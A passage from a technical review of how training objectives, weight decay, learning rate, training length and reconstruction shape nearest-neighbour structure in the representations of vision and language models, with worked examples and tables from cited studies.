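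The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124, so models that resemble each other more than most on one dataset usually do so on another. The correlation measures how consistent the pattern of similarity is across datasets, not how similar the models are or what proportion of neighbours they share. A group of models could have low CKA scores on every dataset and still have a correlation of 1, provided that the same pairs were always the most similar.

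Consistency depended most on the training objective. Self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, were the most consistent, and supervised classifiers were the least, especially when compared with models trained on images and text. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie a representation to particular categories, which a new dataset may not contain. Model size mattered less, and convolutional networks and transformers were about equally consistent.

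This supports the view that the objective affects similarity between networks, but the groups also differed in other ways. For example, only image–text models were trained on the very largest datasets, and every model trained on the larger version of ImageNet was a supervised classifier. Ciernik and colleagues found similar trends when they repeated part of the analysis with a more local version of CKA, but they did not count neighbours.

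Their results also limit how widely the Platonic hypothesis applies. On datasets with a single subject, such as flowers, pairs of models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations, but on ImageNet many pairs of accurate models had quite different ones. Varied photographs may allow several successful strategies, such as using the background to recognise an object.

### Agreement between language models

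The most direct counts of shared neighbours come from Wolfram and Schein, who compared 24 language models of 1 to 70 billion parameters from five developers. They used 2,048 web texts and the 10 nearest neighbours of each ($k=10$), so the expected overlap by chance is about 0.005.

In the ice-climbing example, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven neighbours. Llama's layer 30 and Gemma's layer 40 shared six of ten, although Llama's neighbours had changed completely between layers 10 and 30. These results are for one text. A broader indication of agreement is the 51% match that Schiekiera and colleagues found between one model's nearest nouns and a consensus of seven other models.

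Wolfram and Schein found that in all 276 pairs of models, layers at similar relative depths, such as a third of the way through each model, shared more neighbours than layers at different depths. The models are therefore unlikely to agree only because their neighbours are obvious from the input, since obvious neighbours would stay the same from layer to layer. Agreement was about as high in the middle layers as in the first and last ones.

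When one model received English passages and the other received German translations, they shared fewer neighbours, though the pattern across depths remained faintly visible. Wolfram and Schein also compared Gemma-2-9B with a version further trained to follow instructions. The two versions agreed at every depth on web text, but they agreed much less in the later layers on prompts containing instructions. Further training can therefore change the neighbours of the inputs it targets while leaving those of other inputs largely unchanged.

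### What the compared networks have in common

Language models from different companies are mostly transformers, learn to predict the next token, and train on overlapping texts. Agreement between them therefore fits the data, objective and architecture views equally well. Agreement between vision and language models is more informative because their data and objectives differ, although all 17 vision models in the 204 pairs were also transformers.

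None of these studies tested the effect of the optimiser. Ciernik and colleagues grouped their models by objective, training data, architecture and size. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reports that large models tend to develop similar representations across different random seeds, widths, architectures, data and objectives, but does not list the optimiser among these differences. Some of the models may have been trained with different optimisers, but Adam and AdamW were the usual choice for transformers of this kind, so the variation was probably small. The agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that the optimiser is irrelevant.

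Shi and colleagues address the question more directly with two simplified models. The first is an autoencoder made only of linear layers, whose decoder can undo any stretch of the code, so many different codes reproduce the input equally well. They proved that the training procedure selects one of these codes, and that this choice determines whether distances agree between separate runs. The second is a contrastive model with a finite set of inputs. With enough data, two different contrastive objectives produced different distances but in the same order, which would leave every nearest neighbour unchanged.

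In these simplified models, the training procedure and the objective can change the distances between points, but at least some changes of objective don't change which points are neighbours. Experiments confirmed the main predictions within the simplified models, but several predictions failed for trained networks that did not meet the theorems' assumptions.

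## What weight decay, learning rate and training length change

Engineers usually set weight decay, learning rate and training length to lower the loss or keep training stable. These settings can also change which representations are close together, and in a simple linear model we can calculate exactly how.

### Similarities that the predictions leave open

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) analyses linear autoencoders for recommendation systems. A table $X$ records which users chose which items, such as films. The model learns two matrices, $A$ and $B$, so that $XAB^{\top}$ is close to $X$. Each row of $XA$ is a user's vector, each row of $B$ is an item's vector, and their dot product predicts the user's interest in the item.

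Suppose two items have the vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, which are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. If we multiply the first coordinate of every item by 3, they become $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, with a similarity of $(9-1)/10=0.8$. If we multiply the second coordinate instead, they become $(1,3)$ and $(1,-3)$, with a similarity of −0.8. Neither change affects any prediction, as long as we divide the same coordinate of every user's vector by 3. For example, a user at $(2,1)$ has scores of 3 and 1 for the two items. After the first change, the user is at $(2/3,\,1)$ and the scores are still 3 and 1.

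The nearest neighbours change too. A third item at $(-1,1)$ is at first as similar to $(1,1)$ as $(1,-1)$ is. Stretching the first coordinate makes $(1,-1)$ the nearest neighbour of $(1,1)$, while stretching the second makes $(-1,1)$ the nearest.

Some training objectives leave this choice open. One that Steck and colleagues studied is

$$\|X-XAB^{\top}\|^2+\lambda\,\|AB^{\top}\|^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Both terms depend only on the product $AB^{\top}$, so we can stretch $B$ and shrink $A$ to match without changing the objective. The starting weights and the optimiser then determine which of the equally good solutions training reaches. In the most extreme case that Steck and colleagues describe, the model has as many dimensions as items, and one of its best solutions gives every pair of different items a similarity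 of exactly zero.

We have the same freedom when we split the earlier table of adjectives and nouns into word vectors and context vectors. The similarity between "hungry" and "thirsty" is 0.91 if we put all the singular values into the word vectors, 0.63 if we split them evenly between the word and context vectors, and 0 if we put them all into the context vectors.

### How a penalty on each matrix settles the scale

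Weight decay pulls on each matrix separately. Steck and colleagues compare it to a second objective, which replaces the penalty on the product with $\lambda(\|XA\|^2+\|B\|^2)$. Suppose one coordinate contributes $a$ to the users' part of this penalty and $b$ to the items' part. Stretching the items by a factor $c$ along that coordinate, and shrinking the users to match, changes the total to

$$\frac{a}{c^2}+c^2 b.$$

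The penalty is smallest when its two parts are equal, where it equals $2\sqrt{ab}$. In the example with two items, $b=1^2+1^2=2$. If $a$ is also 2, the penalty is 4 without stretching and about 18.2 with the items stretched by 3. Only one scale therefore gives the lowest penalty. The solution can still rotate, but rotations don't change cosine similarities.

The strength of the penalty also affects the similarities. In the best solution, a pattern with singular value $\sigma$ keeps a strength of $\sigma-\lambda$, split evenly between users and items, and it disappears once $\lambda$ reaches $\sigma$. In the adjective table, the pattern that separates "hungry" from "thirsty" is the weakest, with a singular value of about 1.0. Factorising the table with this penalty gives the following similarities:

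| Penalty $\lambda$ | Similarity of "hungry" and "thirsty" |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

As weight decay gets stronger, the representations of related words first move closer together and then become identical. Stopping training early can have a similar effect because weak patterns take the longest to learn.

This penalty selects a unique scale, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether that scale gives the best semantic similarities. They knew of no good measure of semantic similarity, so they simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups and checked how well the item vectors reflected the groups. Three rescalings that the first objective permits gave very different similarities, and the second objective's unique solution gave different ones again. Levy and Goldberg's tests on words offer some support for the even split.

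Earlier work found that models trained with the penalty on the product predict held-out data better, so a developer who chooses the objective by prediction accuracy could end up with arbitrary cosine similarities. Steck and colleagues suggest comparing the rows of predicted scores instead, which no rescaling can change, or training the model on cosine similarity from the start. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, because different layers may have different kinds of regularisation.

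### Word clusters that return with weight decay

In the recommendation model, the penalty on each matrix selects one of many solutions that make the same predictions. Weight decay can also change what a model computes, as it did in the autoencoder that Prieto and colleagues trained on lists of words. This autoencoder uses the same matrix to encode and decode, so stretching the word vectors would change its output.

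The vocabulary contains the $d=10{,}000$ most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, apart from common function words. For each passage, the input $f_i$ is 1 if word $i$ occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The network compresses these 10,000 numbers into $m$ numbers and then reconstructs them. Each word has a vector $w_i$ with $m$ coordinates, and its reconstruction is

$$\hat f_i=\text{ReLU}\Bigl(\|w_i\|^2 f_i+\sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j+b_i\Bigr),$$

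where $b_i$ is a learned constant. The first term comes from the word itself, and the sum comes from the other words in the passage.

The network can reduce the noise that other words contribute by keeping the word vectors as close to perpendicular as possible. A negative $b_i$ together with the ReLU then removes the remaining noise. Reconstructing each word from its own vector requires a squared length $\|w_i\|^2$ of about 1, so the squared weights of all the words add up to about $d$, or 10,000.

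Alternatively, the network can use those contributions. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so if their vectors point in similar directions, the presence of one helps reconstruct the other. In the ideal case, $W^{\top}W$ projects the data onto the $m$ directions in which it varies most. This projection has $m$ eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The sum of the squared weights equals the sum of these eigenvalues, which is $m$.

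With 200 dimensions, the squared lengths total 200 instead of 10,000, so the average word has a squared length of only 0.02. It therefore supplies about 2% of its own reconstruction, and related words must supply the rest. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it favours this solution, which places related words close together. Real word counts don't fit perfectly into $m$ directions, so the smaller weights come with some loss of accuracy.

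Prieto and colleagues saw this pattern in two-dimensional maps of the word vectors. At $m=200$, verbs, proper names and sports terms formed distinct clusters. At $m=800$, the clusters were weaker, but they reappeared when the researchers added weight decay. The mapping method, UMAP, is designed to keep nearby points together but distorts distances, and the researchers did not count neighbours in the original space, so the maps show that broad groups formed but not how many of a word's nearest neighbours belonged to its group.

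Other measurements confirm that the model uses related words. It could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when that was the only word in the input. In 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction.

A smaller experiment shows that a network's size can change which features are neighbours. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders with different numbers of dimensions on the same 12 artificial features, whose correlations formed a circle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the feature vectors also formed a circle, so each feature's neighbours were the ones it correlated with most. With six to ten dimensions, the vectors formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. With 12, every vector was at right angles to all the others, so they no longer formed a circle.

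In the Wikipedia models, this loss happened at different sizes for different words. As $m$ increased, the vectors for the months approached right angles to one another while those for Roman numerals were still in order. A setting that changes the neighbours of "March" may therefore not change those of "VII".

Clusters can form without weight decay, as they did at $m=200$. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also found geometric structure without it, in models wide enough not to need compression. In Prieto and colleagues' experiments, weight decay mattered most when the network had enough room to keep related words apart.

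### Weight decay in language models

Developers of language models often use AdamW with a weight decay of 0.1. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), Han, Bordt and colleagues varied this setting in models of up to 4 billion parameters. They trained some models on 20 tokens of text per parameter and others on 140, then trained them further on specific tasks. The table shows which of the weight decay values they tried worked best.

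| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best decay for initial loss | Best decay after further training on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five rows, the model that predicted text best was not the one that learned new tasks best. Training length also mattered, since the best values were lower for the OLMo-2 model trained on 140 tokens per parameter than for the one trained on 20.

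Han and colleagues fed film reviews and news articles to the models and took the last token's vector at various layers. They then trained linear probes on these vectors to tell whether a review was positive and which of four topics an article covered. With some exceptions, models with more weight decay gave more accurate probes at every layer, and this pattern held in all five groups. In the group with 140 tokens per parameter, raising the decay above 0.1 made the initial loss worse, so better text prediction can't fully explain the better probes.

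The probes show that a straight boundary separates the categories more cleanly, but they don't measure which texts are close together. In the middle layers of Doimo's image classifiers, how well a straight boundary separated the categories didn't match which images were close together.

Han and colleagues also studied the query and key matrices, whose product determines how strongly one token attends to another. Penalising both matrices has the effect we calculated for the recommendation model. When the two are scaled to minimise the penalty, the penalty on each pattern in their product is proportional to the pattern's strength, so weak patterns disappear. As expected, a weight decay of 1.0 cut the product's rank roughly in half, while the default of 0.1 left it nearly full. The prediction is only approximate for AdamW, because its decoupled decay is not equivalent to adding a penalty to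 the objective.

In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that weight decay had the opposite effect on a different matrix, the output matrix. It has one vector per token, whose dot product with the last hidden state gives the token's score. They trained 108 small language models with 4 to 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings. Raising weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 or 0.5 increased the output matrix's effective rank, which means its vectors spread more evenly across the available directions.

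The difference may come from how training updates the output vectors. Each training step pulls the correct token's vector towards the current hidden state and pushes all the others away from it, so many vectors drift in the same direction. Weight decay limits this drift, so it can raise the rank of the output matrix while lowering that of the attention product.

Shifting every output vector by the same amount in the same direction lowers the effective rank and raises cosine similarities, but leaves Euclidean distances unchanged. Part of weight decay's effect on rank could therefore occur without changing which vectors are closest in Euclidean distance. Kulkarni and colleagues did not test this.

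Their results also show that output vectors are a poor guide to the hidden states. The effective rank of the final-layer representations varied much less than that of the output matrix and correlated little with it. The models with the lowest weight decay tended to have output vectors pointing in similar directions, but representations less similar to one another than usual. Weight decay could therefore change the neighbours of the word "elephant" in the output matrix without changing the neighbours of texts about elephants in the hidden states.

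### Shallow, half-trained image networks

Image networks provide older evidence on weight decay and training length. In 2022, Kumar and colleagues trained 722 ImageNet classifiers and scored them on BAPPS, which tests how well a network matches human judgements about distorted image patches. They used 64 by 64 pixel images and varied the networks' depth, width, training length and regularisation.

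Shallow networks scored highest on BAPPS. With standard settings, a six-layer ResNet scored 69.1, slightly above AlexNet's 68.9, while a 200-layer ResNet scored 67.6. EfficientNet-B5, a more accurate classifier, scored 67.2. These differences are substantial because BAPPS scores fall within a narrow range.

The table shows how much the score improved when Kumar and colleagues adjusted only weight decay or only training length. ViT-B/8 and ViT-L/4 are vision transformers.

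| Network | Standard score | Gain from adjusting weight decay | Gain from stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-6 | 69.1 | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 68.2 | +0.7 | +1.5 |
| ResNet-200 | 67.6 | +1.3 | +1.9 |
| ViT-B/8 | 67.6 | +1.3 | +1.1 |
| ViT-L/4 | 67.9 | −0.1 | +0.5 |

The similarity scores of ResNet-50 and ResNet-200 peaked within the first few passes through the data, and those of the transformers peaked after about 60 passes. At these peaks, the ResNets' classification accuracy was only 15% to 25%, and the transformers' was 40% to 50%. Further training raised the networks' accuracy but lowered their similarity scores.

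Both heavy and very light weight decay improved the score. ResNets and transformers both scored worst near their default settings, which also gave the highest accuracy. The gain may therefore come from worse classification rather than from smaller weights. This fits the results for depth, width and training length, where the score also fell once accuracy passed a modest level.

Kumar and colleagues could not find the cause of this pattern. Deeper networks were not consistently less sensitive to the distortions. The pattern remained when they removed skip connections, and also when they used a distance that averages activations over the whole patch, although that distance raised the scores. Training on fewer classes narrowed but did not close the gap between ResNet-6 and ResNet-200.

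The BAPPS score's early peak and later fall resemble the fading of colour and shape in Zhao and colleagues' transformers. But BAPPS compares distorted copies of the same patch, so a falling score does not mean that an elephant image has fewer elephant images among its nearest neighbours. In ResNet152, label agreement at the output rose during training.

### When words find their categories

Different parts of a network can also develop at different times. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) followed the output vectors of Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. They trained probes to recognise 35 broad WordNet categories, such as animals, from a token's output vector.

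In the 160-million-parameter model, the median accuracy of the probes rose from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.87 by the end of training. The probes could recognise all 35 categories by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through. From step 512 onwards, the vectors predicted a token's category better than simple properties such as its length and frequency. The vectors for tokens in the same category must therefore have had something in common early on, though they could still have been far apart in most directions.

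The hidden states developed even earlier. By step 512, a probe on the hidden states of the 6.9-billion-parameter model could classify a sentence's subject as singular or plural almost perfectly. But at that step the model still chose between verb forms such as "is" and "are" no better than chance, because its output vectors were not yet arranged to use that information. A study that compared neighbours this early in training could therefore get very different results for hidden states and output vectors.

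He and colleagues then changed only the output matrix's learning rate. They trained models with 31 million parameters from the same starting weights, on the same text in the same order. They broke the output vectors down into a set of shared directions and recorded when each direction was strongest.

| Learning rate of output matrix | Median step at which directions peaked |
|---|---|
| One quarter of standard | 128 |
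| Standard | 64 |
| Four times standard | 32 |

Early in training, the model whose output matrix had the highest learning rate predicted text much better than the others, but by the end all the models' losses were within 0.06 of one another. In these models, the learning rate strongly affected when the output vectors developed but had little effect on the final loss. Models with equal losses may still differ in which vectors are close together, however, and He and colleagues trained only one model at each setting.

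### Large steps and sparse features

In image classifiers, the learning rate can have more lasting effects. In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) studied a common schedule that starts with a large learning rate and later lowers it. While the rate is large, the loss often stops falling because the weights jump from one side of a valley in the loss to the other instead of settling at the bottom. Yet networks that spent longer in this phase made fewer errors on new data.

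Their explanation relies on the random noise in SGD's gradients, which large steps amplify. In a simple model that multiplies pairs of weights, the noise in one weight is proportional to the size of the other. This kind of noise tends to shrink the weights. If a number is equally likely to rise or fall by 50% at each step, its average change is zero, but one rise and one fall leave $1.5\times0.5=0.75$ of the original, and ten of each leave less than 6%. The gradient keeps restoring the weights needed to fit the data, while the others decay towards zero.

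Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture that the same process makes the features of deeper networks sparse, meaning that only a few distinct neurons respond to each input. They tested this on three image datasets with DenseNets, a type of convolutional network, counting neurons whose activations were almost perfectly correlated as one. At a layer near the output, typically 50% to 60% of neurons gave a distinct, non-zero response to an image after training with small steps, compared with 10% to 20% after training with large steps. None of these networks used weight decay, so it can't explain the difference.

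The networks also differed in how much they had learned. In one setting on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, the error on new images was about 60% with small steps and 35% with large ones. In other networks trained with small steps, the weights in the early and middle layers hardly changed from their random starting values. The difference in sparsity may therefore arise partly because networks trained with small steps learned few useful features.

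Raising the learning rate can make features sparser, but only up to a point. *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* (2024) tested which visual details image classifiers relied on when training started at different learning rates. With small rates, the classifiers used all details about equally. With moderately large rates, they concentrated on details of medium fineness, which are especially useful for recognising objects. This concentration weakened at still larger rates.

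Sparsity also doesn't measure how close points are. The vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ each have one non-zero coordinate. Rotating the space by 45 degrees turns them into roughly $(0.71,0.71)$ and $(-0.71,0.71)$, which have no zeros, but the distance between them stays the same. A learning rate that makes representations sparser may also change their neighbours, but the sparsity alone is not evidence that it does.

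More direct evidence comes from Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. They measured class separation as

$$R^2=1-\frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}},$$

where $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) between representations of the same class, and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ is the average over all pairs. If the averages are 0.2 and 0.8, the separation is 0.75. In their experiments, larger learning rates gave higher separation in the last hidden layer.

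Most of the networks were trained without weight decay until they classified every training image correctly. These networks therefore fitted the training labels equally well, unlike networks compared after a fixed number of steps. The effect of a large learning rate also appeared with other optimisers, including Adam, and in a transformer trained with AdamW.

Many of the datasets Barsbey and colleagues used contain a misleading shortcut. In Colored MNIST, for example, a digit's colour matches its class in 97.5% of training images but is unrelated to its class in the test images. Networks trained with larger learning rates relied less on colour and more on shape. This suggests that raising the learning rate might change a green 3's neighbours from other green digits to other 3s, though they did not examine neighbours.

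Their explanation starts from the finding that networks learn easy shortcuts first. Large learning rates make the scores grow quickly, so the network becomes confidently wrong about the few images that break the shortcut. We can calculate the effect for two classes. If the shortcut's answer scores 1 higher than the other, the cross-entropy loss is 0.31 for an image that fits the shortcut and 1.31 for one that breaks it. If it scores 5 higher, the losses are 0.007 and 5.01. When 2.5% of images break the shortcut, their share of the total loss rises from about 10% to 95%. Training then concentrates on those images, which the network can get right only by using something other than colour.

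This mechanism could change neighbours considerably in a dataset with a strong shortcut, but we can infer little from it about data without one. Barsbey and colleagues found similar trends on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where networks trained with larger learning rates relied less on the background. However, their main charts rescale each measure to its own range, so they show the direction of the effect but not its size. Class separation is also an average over all pairs of images, so it can rise without any image's nearest neighbours changing.

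The evidence for language models is thinner. Kulkarni and colleagues multiplied the standard learning rate by factors from 0.1 to 100. The loss changed considerably, but the effective rank of the output matrix barely did. Models trained on more text had a higher rank, but all the models trained for the same number of steps, so those with 16 times as much text also had 16 times as many tokens per batch. Larger batches raised the rank in a separate comparison, so the effect of the extra text is unclear.

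None of these learning-rate studies counts nearest neighbours. The image studies measure sparsity, the use of visual details and class separation. The language-model studies measure rank, loss and the timing of changes in the output vectors.

In models trained with AdamW, the effects of learning rate and weight decay are also hard to separate, because raising the learning rate strengthens the decay. Han and colleagues varied both settings in a model with 1 billion parameters and found that more decay consistently improved performance on later tasks. They measured task performance rather than neighbours, so we don't know whether the two settings affect neighbours independently.

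## Autoencoders compared with classifiers and contrastive models

Autoencoders and classifiers have different training objectives, whereas changing weight decay or learning rate leaves the objective unchanged. An autoencoder must reproduce both the elephant and the sky in a photograph, while a classifier only has to name the elephant. Several experiments have tested how much class information reconstruction captures and how strongly that information affects which points are neighbours.

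### Why reconstruction favours colour and layout

An autoencoder usually minimises the squared difference between the original pixels and the reconstructed ones. If the encoder and decoder are linear and the code has $K$ numbers, the best code keeps the first $K$ principal components of the images. The remaining error is

$$\sum_{i>K}\lambda_i,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along component $i$, in decreasing order. A component's value to the autoencoder depends only on its variance, not on what it reveals about the objects in the picture. Replacing a bright sky with a dark forest changes thousands of pixels together, while removing a tusk changes only a few. Broad patterns of colour and brightness therefore come first.

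In an invented example, each photograph has a brightness and a shape score, which is 1 for elephants and 0 for minivans. An elephant at noon is at $(9,1)$, an elephant at dusk at $(2,1)$, and a minivan at noon at $(8,0)$. The table shows distances from the elephant at noon under three codes.

| Code | Distance to elephant at dusk | Distance to minivan at noon | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
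| Brightness only | 7 | 1 | Minivan |
| Brightness and shape | 7 | 1.41 | Minivan |
| Brightness and ten times shape | 7 | 10.05 | Elephant |

If brightness varies more than shape across the collection and the two are unrelated, an autoencoder with a one-number code learns the first code. The second and third codes both allow perfect reconstruction, because the decoder can divide the shape score by ten. A linear classifier can also separate elephants from minivans perfectly with either code, but only the third makes the other elephant the nearest neighbour.

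### How much the main components reveal about class

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, trained a classifier on Tiny ImageNet photographs with some principal components removed. The classifier got 45% of test images right with only the top components, which held 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with only the bottom components, which held 20%.

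However, the bottom set contains many more components than the top set. Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024), in *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, compared groups with equal numbers of components on CIFAR-10. The groups with the highest variance gave the best accuracy, though even the lowest-variance group reached 20%, twice the chance level. The two results are compatible if a typical high-variance component carries more class information than a typical low-variance one, but the low-variance components carry more in total because there are so many of them.

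A short code could therefore still capture useful information about an image's class. To estimate how much, Balestriero and LeCun calculated how well a linear classifier could fit the labels using only the first $K$ components. For images without backgrounds, a code one-fifth the size of the input was enough for a good fit. For Tiny ImageNet, the fit improved only in proportion to $K$, so choosing components for reconstruction did little to help classification.

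In the autoencoders that Balestriero and LeCun trained, the top components also appeared exponentially faster than the bottom ones. Reconstructions can therefore look good long before the code contains the finer details that help identify objects.

### Equal reconstruction with different codes

Balestriero and LeCun also trained pairs of ResNet34 autoencoders on photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Both networks in a pair had the same settings, but one was also trained to predict the class from its code. The two had the same reconstruction error on both training and test images, but across all the autoencoders, classification accuracy at a given reconstruction error ranged from 50% to almost 90%.

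As expected, training with labels improved classification, but it did not make reconstruction worse, so the reconstruction objective does not favour the better code. The experiment measured accuracy rather than neighbours, but the elephant example shows that neighbours can also differ between codes that reconstruct equally well. As in the linear autoencoders of Shi and colleagues, reconstruction alone therefore does not determine which points are neighbours.

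### Which kinds of noise help

A denoising autoencoder receives a damaged image and has to reproduce the undamaged one. The kind of damage matters. Balestriero and LeCun proved that in the linear case, adding independent Gaussian noise to every pixel has no effect on how well the code supports any later task. The noise adds the same variance $\sigma^2$ to every component, so keeping component $i$ now reduces the error by

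$$\frac{\lambda_i^2}{\lambda_i+\sigma^2}.$$

This still increases with $\lambda_i$, so the ranking of the components stays the same and the code keeps the same ones.

Hiding whole patches can change the ranking. Suppose pattern A has a variance of 3 and lies within one patch, while pattern B has a variance of 1 and is spread evenly over 16 other patches. Without masking, a one-number code keeps A. If we hide each patch with a probability of 0.75, A is visible only a quarter of the time, and keeping it reduces the expected error by $0.25\times3=0.75$. Some of B is almost always visible, and the code can use that part to estimate the rest. Keeping B reduces the error by

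$$\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{0.75}{0.25\times16}}\approx0.84,$$

so the code now keeps B. Masking favours patterns that extend across an image, such as the body of an elephant, over details confined to one patch. Evening light also extends across an image, so masking doesn't guarantee that the code will favour objects.

Balestriero and LeCun's calculations for real datasets show this dependence on the data. Masking helped on CIFAR-100, where reconstruction and classification were poorly aligned. On a set of handwritten Arabic digits, where the two were already well aligned, masking hurt unless the masks covered single pixels. The best patch size varied between datasets, and the benefit shrank as the code got larger.

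The best-known network of this type is the masked autoencoder (MAE), a vision transformer that typically sees a quarter of an image's patches and reconstructs the rest. Balestriero and LeCun report that masking raises its ImageNet accuracy from about 50% to 74%. Later work has examined how to choose the masks:

- *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026) found that changing the mask during training, instead of keeping it fixed, improved linear-probe accuracy by almost 18 points on a 100-class version of ImageNet.
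- *From Pixels to Components* (2025) hid principal components instead of patches. After 200 epochs, this method had higher linear-probe accuracy than an MAE trained for 800.

### Nearest neighbours on ImageNet

The DINO family of models learns without labels or reconstruction, using a method called self-distillation. A "student" network is trained to match its output for one crop of a photograph to a "teacher" network's output for another crop. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Like contrastive learning, this brings the representations of crops from the same photograph together, but it doesn't explicitly push those of different photographs apart.

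Researchers often test such models by k-NN accuracy. For each test photograph, they find the $k$ training photographs with the highest cosine similarity and predict its class by a vote among them, with closer neighbours counting for more. This test is more lenient than label agreement. If the test photograph shows an elephant, and 6 of its 20 equally close neighbours are elephants while the other 14 each come from a different class, label agreement is 0.3 but the vote is correct.

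*DINOv2* (2023) gives k-NN accuracy on ImageNet alongside the accuracy of a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the same representations.

| Model | Training | k-NN | Linear probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, ViT-H | Reconstructing hidden patches | 49.4% | 76.6% | 27.2 |
| DINO, ViT-S | Self-distillation | 78.6% | 79.2% | 0.6 |
| iBOT, ViT-L | Self-distillation and masking | 72.9% | 82.3% | 9.4 |
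| CLIP, ViT-L | Contrastive, images and text | 79.8% | 84.3% | 4.5 |
| DINOv2, ViT-g | Self-distillation and masking | 83.5% | 86.5% | 3.0 |

MAE and DINO both learned from the standard ImageNet photographs without labels. Their linear-probe accuracies differ by less than 3 points, but DINO's k-NN accuracy is 29 points higher, even though its network is much smaller. MAE's representations therefore contain much of the information needed to identify the class, but this information has less influence on which images are close together than it does in DINO. The other models used larger or different training sets, so we can't attribute their scores to the objective alone.

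The table doesn't include classifiers trained on labels. The nearest comparison is Doimo's vision transformer, which has a label agreement of 0.75 at its output. We would expect a much lower figure from MAE, since label agreement is the stricter test, but the classifier's figure was measured on photographs from its own training set.

Other comparisons also show larger gaps with k-NN than with a linear probe. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) reports that DINO outperformed other self-supervised methods on a small vision transformer by 3.5 points with a linear probe and by 7.9 points with k-NN. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), which introduced DINO, reports a similar effect of architecture. The gap between a vision transformer and a ResNet-50 was much larger with k-NN than with a linear classifier.

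### Changing the distances more than the information

DINOv2 starts from iBOT and adds changes to the training recipe one at a time, measuring both scores after each. The table shows some of these changes and the total for the whole sequence.

| Change | Effect on k-NN | Effect on linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Two methods for stabilising training | +0.9 | −1.2 |
| KoLeo, an added term in the objective | +2.3 | +0.6 |
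| Adjusted warm-up schedules | +1.1 | +0.2 |
| Larger batches | +1.2 | +0.9 |
| All changes, including others | +7.5 | +1.3 |

The developers chose the recipe for its k-NN accuracy, which partly explains why that score improved more. In the first row, the two scores even move in opposite directions. KoLeo pushes each representation away from its nearest neighbour in the batch. In a separate test, it raised a score for retrieving pictures of the same landmark from 55.6 to 63.9, but raised linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet by only half a point.

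The clearest evidence about reconstruction comes from *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (Calvo-González, Saied and Fleuret, 2026). They used a frozen encoder, DINOv3, the newest version of DINO, which represents an image as a 16 by 16 grid of vectors. They then combined each block of 16 vectors into one in four ways. One was a linear map with an added constant, trained together with a decoder to reconstruct the original image. The other three did not involve reconstructing images.

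| How the vectors were combined | k-NN | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Not combined | 76.0% | 85.3% |
| Map learned for image reconstruction | 63.2% | 80.8% |
| Average | 76.0% | 85.3% |
| Principal components | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Random projection | 75.7% | 84.2% |

The learned map lowered k-NN accuracy by almost 13 points and linear-probe accuracy by less than 5. Compression alone can't explain the drop, because a random projection to the same size left k-NN accuracy almost unchanged. The encoder, data and code size were the same, so the difference is strong evidence that learning to reconstruct images can make neighbours less informative about class.

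The learned map also retained only 38% as much of the variation in DINOv3's vectors as the principal components did. An autoencoder tends to preserve the high-variance parts of whatever it is trained to reproduce. This one was trained to reproduce the image, not the vectors, and the directions in which the vectors varied most were not the most useful for that.

These k-NN scores are not directly comparable with DINOv2's, because Calvo-González and colleagues combined seven layers of the encoder and averaged over the whole image. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its largest model has an average linear-probe accuracy of 93.0% across 12 smaller collections, including ones of flowers, food and cars. A SigLIP model, trained on images with text, averages 93.7% on the same collections.

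Fine-tuning, which continues training the whole network on labels, can recover information that the original distances hardly reflected. Balestriero and LeCun report that MAE's ImageNet accuracy is about 70% when the network is frozen and 84% after fine-tuning. For DINOv2's largest model, accuracy rises only from 86.5% to 88.5%. But fine-tuning changes the representations, so a high fine-tuned score isn't evidence that the original network had good neighbours.

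### Image generators built on semantic encoders

Image generators provide another comparison between the two types of space. Many are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. To save computation, they usually work on a compressed code that a decoder then turns into pixels. That code traditionally comes from a variational autoencoder (VAE), an autoencoder that represents each image as a small cloud of possible codes.

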